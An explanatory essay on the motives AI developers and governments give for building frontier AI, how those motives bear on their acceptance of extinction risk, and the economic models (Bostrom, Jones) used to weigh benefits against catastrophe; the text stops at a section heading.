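# Why companies and governments say they are building advanced AI, and how their reasons shape their attitude to risk

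## Who builds frontier AI, what reasons they give, and how motives can be tested

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. Training these models takes so much computing power that few organisations can afford it. Most of those that can are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Their strongest foreign rivals, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. The US and Chinese governments buy from and regulate these companies, and compete with each other over the technology.

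All of them give reasons for the work. These reasons matter beyond public relations, because a company that builds AI to cure disease, a company that builds it to earn money and a state that builds it to outpace a rival may make different choices about the same danger.

### Stated purposes

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company says it exists to help the world safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the founders expected the technology to matter so much that "we really needed to do a good job of building it". Google DeepMind promises to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Google's chief executive,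 Sundar Pichai, said the laboratory's reorganisation in August 2026 would accelerate work on AGI, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*. xAI says it wants to understand the universe.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that Meta has set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence and that Alibaba's chief executive has named AGI as the company's primary objective. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that true AGI would mean economic growth of 10%. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cites Nadella's figure and lists DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build AGI.

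The US and Chinese governments talk more about being ahead of other countries. The Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and China's government has aimed since 2017 to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building AGI, says military leaders also fear that the first country to build AGI would gain a lead nobody could close. Governments seldom state this motive, and public strategies cannot settle whether the essay is right, because its claim is about private conversations.

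### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

AGI most commonly means an AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and the definitions METR has collected differ in a way that is relevant to motive. A 1997 paper on international security defined AGI partly by its use in industrial or military operations. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial threshold of $100 billion in profits.

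*Keep the Future Human* takes the charter's wording as a sign that the real aim is to replace workers, since wages make up a substantial share of the roughly $100 trillion world economy. The wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because paid work is also the broadest readily measurable sample of human ability. A developer with no interest in the money spent on wages might well have chosen the same words.

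Superintelligence means an AI far better than people at such work. Some writers require it to surpass the brightest human minds in every field, while others require it to surpass the combined intelligence of humanity. Many who expect superintelligence think it would follow AGI quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building more capable AI systems.

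An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. People could survive such a loss, for instance by living under AI systems or a small group that commands them, with no prospect of ever taking power back. People in the industry usually call the probability of catastrophe from AI "p(doom)", but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use the term to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

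### Builders who fear what they build

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that said "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, were among the signatories, and their companies continued to build advanced AI.

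Since then, some leaders have put numbers on the danger and others have declined to. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go very well. Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) gives a range of 10% to 25% for Amodei and 10% to 20% for Musk. In July 2026 Altman would not offer even a range but called the odds "very low", according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Pichai said in 2025 that he was optimistic, but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In October 2026 Hassabis warned of a nearer danger, critical disruption from AI agents that break into computer networks, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026).

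Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) but ranks below the company's top leaders, gave the starkest recent estimate. In September 2026 he said he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares this to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

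Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10% for the risk from AI sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, has called all such estimates wild guesses. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The figures also measure different things. Amodei's 25% covers every very bad outcome, while Hubinger's 10% covers only the death of everyone, so comparing them doesn't show which man is more worried. But Shendruk's objection applies only to the precision of the estimates, and a person who honestly believes that the chance is somewhere between 1% and 30% still owes an explanation for continuing to build advanced AI.

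### Three framings and the participation argument

Companies and governments explain why they build AI using a few framings. A framing is a way of presenting why anyone should build AI, and it determines what counts as success, loss and acceptable risk. In the civilisational framing, AI is worth building for what it will do for humanity as a whole, such as curing disease or ending scarcity. In the commercial framing, the reason is revenue and a return for investors. In the security framing, a country or alliance must lead in AI to defend itself or keep its power.

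The participation argument is that powerful AI will arrive whatever any single developer does, so it is better for a careful developer to build it first or stay ahead. Unlike the other three reasons, this argument has no goal of its own, and someone with any of the three goals can add it to their case. For each of these ways of reasoning, the table gives the position of an imaginary person who uses only that one.

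| | What this person seeks | What going slowly loses | Expected view of regulation | Expected view of existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisational framing | Health, knowledge and plenty for people everywhere | Lives and welfare that earlier progress would have saved | Welcome if it makes catastrophe less likely, unwelcome if it only delays the benefits | The gravest cost of all, since extinction would cancel every benefit |
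| Commercial framing | Revenue, profit and a return for investors | Customers, staff and capital, which move to faster rivals | Tolerable if light and equally binding on competitors | A matter of liability and reputation |
| Security framing | A military and economic lead over rival states | The lead, perhaps for good | Strict on rivals' access to chips and models, loose at home | Smaller than the danger of a hostile state in front |
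| Participation argument | A careful developer at the front when powerful AI arrives | Influence, which passes to less careful developers | Support for rules that bind everyone, reluctance to stop alone | Serious, and the very reason to take part |

Investors in an AI company can lose no more money than they put in, but human extinction would kill about eight billion people, nearly all of whom own no shares in the company. An investor who considers only financial returns therefore has little reason to pay for safety beyond what is needed to prevent accidents that would hurt the business.

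The national security argument assumes that whoever wins the race to build advanced AI can control it. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state to automate AI research will pull further and further ahead, turn that lead into new weapons, and then be able to disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. Without the assumption of control, the same forecast of rapid progress becomes what they call the "extinction doctrine", in which nobody gains from winning the race. Much of the disagreement between people who invoke national security and people who invoke extinction is therefore about the engineering question of whether advanced AI can be controlled, and their values may be quite close.

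### How to weigh evidence of a motive

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so outsiders have to infer it from what people say and do. A statement or action is stronger evidence of a motive when someone would lose more by faking it.

Public essays, interviews and mission statements are the weakest evidence of motive. They take little effort to produce, and the people who make them have customers, recruits and lawmakers in mind. Their tone reveals little, because both alarm and calm can be salesmanship. Many readers took Hubinger's figure for a blunder or for fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic had prompted Hubinger's post, wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice more fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his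 post. In the month when he and Altman both called for slower development, Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

Some writers on AI safety have therefore asked developers to publish a statement that outsiders could check. The company would say that it is trying to build AGI and that this could cause human extinction, explain which features of its situation make building AGI the best course anyway, and list the observations that would lead it to stop. A more modest version asks only for the leadership's probabilities of a clearly defined outcome, such as the death of more than a billion people. One objection is that a candid company might lose customers to a competitor that dismissed the risk as scaremongering, and that regulators might single it out. But Amodei has repeated his 25% estimate in public without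 obvious harm to Anthropic's sales, though a remark in an interview commits a company less than a statement it publishes itself. The stopping conditions are the valuable part of the statement, because a developer that named them and later ignored them would have given outsiders evidence about its motives.

A prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, is stronger evidence than an essay because the law makes the company liable for misleading statements in it. Anthropic has filed one. But liability also leads lawyers to list every hazard they can think of, so a warning of catastrophe in a prospectus is weaker evidence of what the directors believe than an account of who controls the company and how it earns its money.

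Private records rank higher still, because people seldom write diaries, emails or messages to colleagues to impress the public. Lawsuits sometimes make these records public. But an email may be written to win over a co-founder, and each side in a lawsuit picks the pages that help its case.

The strongest evidence of motive comes from costly signals, which are acts that give up money, speed or favour. Altman told Shontell that he would readily defy OpenAI's investors if safety required a pause or a complete stop. That statement should be given the same weight as the essays, but actually halting against the investors' wishes would be among the best evidence possible.

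### Telling the framings apart

An expensive action does not by itself show why someone took it, because it may fit every motive equally well. Building a huge data centre costs billions, for example, but it fits all four motives in the table. An action helps tell two motives apart only if they would lead to different choices.

In probability theory, a piece of evidence E multiplies the odds of motive A against motive B by P(E | A) / P(E | B), the ratio of the chances of seeing E under each motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company devoted to humanity's benefit would publish an essay on safety 95% of the time, and a company devoted to profit 90% of the time. The essay then multiplies the odds of benevolence by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose each company has finished a lucrative but worrying model, which the benevolent company would shelve 50% of the time and the profit-seeking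 one 10% of the time. Shelving the model multiplies the odds of benevolence by five. Releasing it multiplies the odds of profit-seeking by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, because the benevolent company would also release it half the time.

Such chances are hard to judge in real cases, partly because caution can be profitable. According to a reporter in a broadcast carried by TPT, an American public television station, Coxon was drawn from OpenAI to Anthropic by its reputation for safety, a few months before he resigned. A reputation that attracts skilled researchers is a business asset. Under the commercial framing, a company would therefore also spend on safety research, at least up to a point, and the cases most useful for testing motives are those where further spending would not be profitable.

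### Mixed motives, and people within organisations

People usually have more than one motive. The head of a laboratory may want to cure cancer, grow rich and be remembered for it, and as long as one course of action serves all three, he or she may not know which matters most. Some motives fit no framing. Musk said in 2025 that even if AI turned out badly he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", which sounds more like curiosity than an argument for building it.

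Self-interest does not prove insincerity either. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and weapons while executives grow very rich. Lennard may be right about the effect, but that does not show that the executives are pretending, because a warning can be both honest and profitable. People are slow to question comfortable beliefs, and the belief that one's own company is the safest developer is especially comfortable. Researchers who decide that the work is wrong also tend to leave, as Coxon did, so those who stay and are promoted are likely to believe sincerely in what suits the company.

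A company may fail to act on its leader's motives, even when they are good. Coxon's complaint, as TPT's guest summarised it, was that no private company, Anthropic or any other, could do this work safely under pressure from competitors and from the race with China. Suppose that two chief executives would each prefer that both slow down, but whichever slows alone loses customers and staff to the other. Without an agreement that each can trust, both press on, even though neither wants that outcome.

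A company's leader can also change, so predicting what the company will do requires knowing about its owners, contracts and rivals as well as the person in charge. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive at Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, in a restructuring that followed model delays and a string of prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). These events don't show that he lost the job because he was cautious. But Pichai presented the new arrangement as a way to go faster, and a parent company's decision can change a laboratory's pace.

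## Benefit to humanity: the argument and the risk it would justify

Tens of millions of people die every year from disease and old age, and hundreds of millions live in extreme poverty. A technology that could end most of this would be worth some danger. The leaders of AI companies have described the possible benefits at length but have said much less about how much danger those benefits would justify, a question that economists and philosophers have tried to answer.

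### The argument in the leaders' essays

Written out step by step, the argument for building AI to benefit humanity is roughly this:

1. Disease, poverty and early death do immense harm today.
2. Advanced AI would end much of that harm far sooner than people could without it.
3. The benefits would reach people in general, including those who own no part of the technology.
4. The risk of a permanent catastrophe is small enough for the benefits to outweigh it.
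5. Waiting would cost more than it would save.
6. So companies should build advanced AI, and soon.

The chief executives rarely state the argument this bluntly, and some would hesitate to endorse the claim about waiting. Most of what they write is about the good AI could do.

In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away (Morris, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, 2024). He said it could help people fix the climate, found a space colony and discover all of physics (VentureBeat, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*). He conceded that the story would not be entirely positive, but argued that the benefits were so large that people owed it to themselves to find a way through the risks. The size of the benefits is a good reason to try to make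 AI safe, but a weaker reason to build it if that attempt might fail. Altman did not say what level of risk would be too high.

In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) imagined a world that cures all diseases and gives people more time with their families. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, he proposed solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. This would make safety a condition of the benefits. But he also announced that "the takeoff has started", and he did not explain what OpenAI would do if superintelligence came within reach while alignment was still unsolved. A critic replied in *Thanks For the Memos* that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it won't be.

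In his September 2025 post *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman argued for building more data centres because of how they could benefit humanity. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might find a cure for cancer or provide a tutor for every student on earth, and that nobody wants to have to choose between them. He also gave a commercial reason a few lines later, calling more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue".

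Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is about ten times as long as *The Intelligence Age* and more careful. He guessed that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He expected this to bring cures for most infectious diseases, the end of most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. He also thought sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's present income per person within a decade. He discussed what might hold AI back, including the speed of physical experiments, missing data and human institutions. In January 2026 he published a companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He treated the arrival of powerful AI as a test that humanity has to survive and argued that stopping was not realistic. By September he was calling for slower development.

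Other leaders make narrower promises. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade, and Musk expects AI and robots to make work optional. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" in July 2025, meaning AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people and stay within limits. Zuckerberg was responding to the worry that only a few would benefit, and Suleyman to the worry about losing control. But giving everyone a superintelligent assistant does nothing in itself to prevent extinction, and a company that limits its own systems gains little safety if its competitors don't limit theirs.

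On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that human empowerment was both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI laboratories to agree on such limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. In this version of the argument, the benefits no longer justify building the most capable AI possible, because beyond some point more capability would take away the control that makes the benefits worth having.

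### What two of the essays have in common

Emilio Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, thinks essays like these do more than describe the future. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace* using critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how a text's wording and omissions support the writer's position. Barkett first studied how each essay argues and handles uncertainty, then looked for features the essays share despite their differences in length and tone.

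Barkett identifies four rhetorical operations that the essays share. In "self-exemption", the writer rejects the role of prophet but makes prophecies anyway. Amodei, for example, says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then forecasts the defeat of most diseases. In "teleological naturalization", the writer presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences and leaves out the investors and executives who chose to fund AI. In "qualified acknowledgment", the writer admits a risk but doesn't let it affect the conclusion. In "implicit indispensability", the writer describes a future that people could reach only through companies like his own, and doesn't mention revenue, investors or competitors.

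Two rivals with different personalities wrote in the same way, so Barkett concludes that the pattern comes at least partly from their companies' position. Two essays are a small sample for that conclusion. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity, that there is no directly comparable company to contrast them with, and that a close reading cannot show whether the essays persuaded any reader.

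The claim that Altman exempts himself also rests on one sentence, in which he concedes that the story will not be entirely positive. He doesn't disavow prophecy there, so the sentence fits "qualified acknowledgment" better, which leaves only one essay as evidence of self-exemption. Implicit indispensability is hard to test too, because an essay would look like advertising if it praised the company and is counted as subtler advertising if it ignores the company.

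Later writing by the same two men departs from the pattern. Altman mentioned revenue openly in *Abundant Intelligence*, OpenAI's statement of November 2026 lists a commercial view of AI beside a national and a human one, and Amodei wrote a whole essay about the dangers. The sense that AI is bound to arrive has persisted more than the rest of the pattern. As Barkett says, none of this shows that the leaders are wrong about what AI will do.

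### The break-even risk

Let V0 be the value of people's lives without advanced AI, let V1 be their value if AI succeeds, and count extinction as zero. If p is the probability of extinction, then building AI has an expected value of (1 − p) × V1. This is more than V0 as long as p is below the break-even risk:

p* = 1 − V0/V1

Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average and that successful AI would raise this to 120. Someone who cared only about the expected number of years would then accept a risk of up to about 67% that everybody dies (p* = 1 − 40/120).

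The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to bring the risks of superintelligence to public attention, uses the same formula with larger numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that medicine developed by superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years and the break-even risk 97%. The paper's tables also cover a much more modest success, in which AI adds only 20 years to the remaining 40. The break-even risk is then 33%, or 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

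Bostrom says that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. The comparison is partly fair, because everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. But the high percentages of risk that the argument would justify depend on several assumptions that many people would reject.

One assumption is that a life three times as long is three times as valuable. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin for a doubled lifespan if tails meant immediate death. He therefore also tries a version in which later years count for somewhat less, using a rate of decline from health economics research. For the choice between 40 and 120 years, that rate lowers the break-even risk from 67% to about 56%.

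The size of V1 is also open to doubt. *Altman to humanity* (2026), published on Resilience, an environmental nonprofit's website, criticizes the industry for relying on what AI will supposedly do rather than what it can do now. If AI added only five years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/45, or about 11%.

The formula also treats a 97% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that p could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that AI kills, which allows this reading. Many people would find the certain death of 97% of people monstrous even if the survivors lived for a very long time. Bostrom says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, and the simplest of them clearly should not be used alone to justify one.

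### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

AI leaders promise both greater wealth and better health, but these benefits justify very different amounts of risk. Stanford economist Charles Jones showed why in a paper that compares the benefits of faster growth with the danger of extinction.

The first of two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) describes an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. People grow richer as they use it, so they have more to lose by dying. They should stop once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10. Americans today value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so they start at about 6 years of consumption.

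How soon they reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, already below 6, so they should never switch the AI on. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), quotes Jones as calling the one-in-three result surprising.

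The annual risks in this model are invented, as Jones says. The second model avoids the need to choose one. It asks what single, immediate risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI, compared with ordinary growth of 2% a year and a life expectancy of 100. Jones obtained these cutoffs:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, and death rates halve |
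|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (slowly) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 (quickly) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The figure of 7.1% for infinite consumption is small because welfare has a ceiling when γ is 2. On Jones's scale, an average American today has a welfare of 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. The break-even formula therefore gives a risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Ordinary economic growth would provide half the gain anyway, which leaves 7.1%.

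In the model, the value of longer lives has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years and, after discounting future years, raises the value of a life by a third. That gain would justify a risk of about 25% even with no increase in wealth.

So the leaders' argument depends mainly on the promise of cures, at least for people in rich countries. Hubinger estimates the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10%. If γ is 2 or more, wealth alone can't justify that risk. The risk may be acceptable if AI would double the human lifespan. Poor people have more to gain from extra consumption, and Jones notes that they would accept more risk to get it.

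Jones published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* in an economics journal in 2024. Readers in AI safety discussed the draft soon after its release. In the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, one reader objected that it leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so overvalues gambles that risk it. Jones acknowledges part of this. His models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and he says people who see a difference might want lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

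### Whether to wait depends on who counts

All of these cutoffs compare building AI with never building it. A developer can also build it later, after more safety research. When the choice is between building now and building later, the size of the benefits matters much less than what the extra time achieves.

Suppose first that only people now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, which comes to 62 million a year or 0.75% of the world's population. Call that share d. If p is the risk of extinction today and q is the risk after a year of further safety work, then a year's delay is worthwhile when

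p − q > d × (1 − q)

For waiting to be the better choice, the year must reduce the risk by about three quarters of a percentage point. A fall from 10% to 9% would save around 80 million lives on average, while at most 62 million would be lost by waiting, so it would be better to wait. If the risk fell only to 9.5%, the year would save about 40 million lives, and it would be better to go ahead. Waiting would in fact lose fewer than 62 million lives, since no AI could prevent every death from the day of its release.

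Bostrom extends the reasoning to delays of any length, assuming that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If that fraction is a tenth, the best choice is no delay when the risk starts at 5%, about eight months when it starts at 20%, and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. The longest waits are best when safety research is neither very slow, which makes waiting pointless, nor very fast, which soon removes most of the risk. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

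These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom's model has 2.5% of people dying each year. He gets that figure by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left are equally likely to die in every year. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, and the actual rate is less than a third of his. The death rate makes a large difference to the delay at the levels of risk that people inside the companies take seriously. For a 10% risk of extinction that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives no delay with a death rate of 2.5%, but a delay of nearly five years with 0.75%. The second figure is slightly too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

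Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. The advice is sensible if a developer that reaches AGI can keep it contained and is willing to wait. But if competitors are a few weeks behind, a developer that has raced to build AGI may be unable to pause without being overtaken.

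Now suppose that future generations count as much as people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the galaxies around our own. Assuming ten trillion stars with ten billion people around each, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years and any realistic delay lasts for decades at most, so a delay would lose a minute fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same calculation, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a hundred million.

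Bostrom's two papers are consistent. In 2003 he noted that someone who cares only about existing people has reason to want speed, since those people need the technology before they die, and the 2026 paper works out that case. He left the interests of future generations for later work. Company leaders who talk of benefiting "humanity" seldom say which people they mean, and their argument can support a delay of a few months or of many centuries depending on whom they include.

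One of Jones's results seems to contradict this. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for an AI that brings infinite consumption falls to about 3% (with γ at 2), as one would expect. But when the same AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because an enormous number of future people would enjoy the longer lives. This result depends on the model's assumption that a society that refuses AI never gets those longer lives. If it could get them later and more safely, concern for future people would again favour patience. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further.

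### The accelerationist version

Accelerationists believe that society should develop AI as fast as possible, and they rely heavily on the argument that delay does harm. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

The conclusion does follow if only people now alive count and the danger is very small. In Bostrom's main table, a developer facing a 1% risk should launch immediately unless safety research could remove nearly all of that risk within a year. The conclusion also follows if delay would not improve safety and the benefits are large enough. Accelerationists therefore need to show that the risk is low or that extra time would not reduce it. The number of people who die each day, however terrible, is not evidence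 of either. Nor can accelerationists strengthen their case by appealing to a vast human future in space, because the larger that future is, the more important it is to avoid extinction.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, responded angrily to Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he describes both that paper and a recent text by Amodei as accelerationist, and calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. He adds that he is 58 and that the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should usually want AI sooner than younger people do, because they have less time to wait for it. Häggström's reaction is still consistent with that reasoning if he thinks the risk is high and that more time would reduce it.

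### Consent, distribution and inevitability

Patients normally agree to risky surgery, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they agree to the risks of superintelligence, and most of them have no influence over the companies involved. Barkett similarly complains that people in poor countries appear in the leaders' essays as the main beneficiaries but have no say in what companies build or what risks they take.

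One reply, based on Bostrom's argument, is that doing without AI also exposes people to a danger they never chose, because they will go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. This is true, and it means that no available option has everyone's consent, but it doesn't follow that a company may decide for everyone. Bostrom finds that old, sick and poor people should generally want AI earlier than young, comfortable people. Where interests conflict like this, a legislature or an international agreement has a better claim to decide than an executive whose company will profit from one of the outcomes.

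People may also refuse the gamble for reasons unrelated to how long they will live, such as concern for their grandchildren or for whether humanity continues at all. One reader raised this kind of objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and predicted that others would cite the paper to support acceleration despite its disclaimers. The reply was that the interests of existing people might be one voice in a "moral parliament" of several ethical views. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it means nobody should read the 97% as a recommendation.

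The leaders' argument also assumes that the benefits will be widely shared. Everyone faces the same risk of extinction, but someone might have only a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment in the earlier example, where AI raises the remaining years of life from 40 to 120. That person can expect 48 years if AI succeeds, so their break-even risk falls from 67% to 17%.

Altman has long said that superintelligence should be widely accessible. Fortune reported that he called for a "New Deal" in April 2026 to address its effects, and that critics described OpenAI's policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Bostrom argues that concern for the worst-off is a reason to develop superintelligence faster, because they have the least to lose and often the least time to wait. This argument holds only if they receive the benefits. A developer that used it in good faith would want firm arrangements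 for sharing those benefits before taking the risk.

The people who decide may also have unusual incentives. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors would accept a higher risk, even if they valued their own survival. Better safety techniques might then fail to make the world safer, because such actors could respond by going ahead sooner.

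Many leaders add that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, disputes this in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), arguing that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He says people doubt this because they assume the dangers will remain abstract and disputed, but if progress is gradual, existing systems will make the threat visible. He is less hopeful about an immediate agreement on AI systems that improve themselves, and a sudden jump in capability would leave governments little time to react.

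Attempts to stop or slow AI could also go wrong. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He thinks the least dangerous kind of pause is one where a leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they are stronger objections to long pauses than to short ones.

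Claiming that advanced AI is inevitable weakens a company's argument from benefits, because if rivals would develop the same cures anyway, the company can take credit only for bringing them forward. Suppose that the field would move three months more slowly without it. Even if AI could prevent every death, the company would save about 15 million lives, or 0.19% of the people now alive. By that measure, its presence is justified only if it adds less than about 0.19 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The company might answer that its presence makes AI safer, but this is the participation argument, which needs evidence about the company's effect on safety and on its rivals, and the number of diseases AI could cure has little bearing on that.

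## Revenue and investors

Building advanced AI costs so much that companies with very different stated purposes, even one that wants only to cure disease, have to make a case to investors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than half of its operating expenses, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

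### Money as the end and as the means

Companies that cite revenue as a reason for building advanced AI present it either as the goal or as a way to pay for computing power and safety research. On the second view, a developer without revenue would have no frontier models to study and little influence over how others build them.

Someone who wants revenue for its own sake and someone who wants it for safety research usually have reason to do the same things, since both need more customers, more capital and better models. Their reasoning differs when a sale adds danger. Suppose releasing a model would bring in $10 billion and raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The first person would ask only what the added risk could cost the company. The second should release the model only if the research funded by the revenue would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 points.

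When a company raises money as a means to another goal, there is no obvious point at which it has enough. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the time it filed its prospectus, and it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). It spent $3.15 billion on its entire staff in the first half of that year, so the salaries of safety researchers could hardly use up those reserves. The case for raising more depends on the cost of computing power for larger models.

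Investors are paying for enormous growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that a valuation of $965 billion would require $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. Anthropic reportedly hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it listed. At PitchBook's ratio of revenue to valuation, $2 trillion would require $715 billion to $930 billion a year, more than ten times the annualized revenue of the third quarter of 2026.

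That would still be less than 1% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, so investors can buy the shares without believing that AI will replace most workers, but they do need it to take on a great deal of new work within a few years. Anthropic encourages this expectation by telling investors that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy". A long delay in capabilities would undermine the forecast that supports the share price.

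### Who pays for a catastrophe
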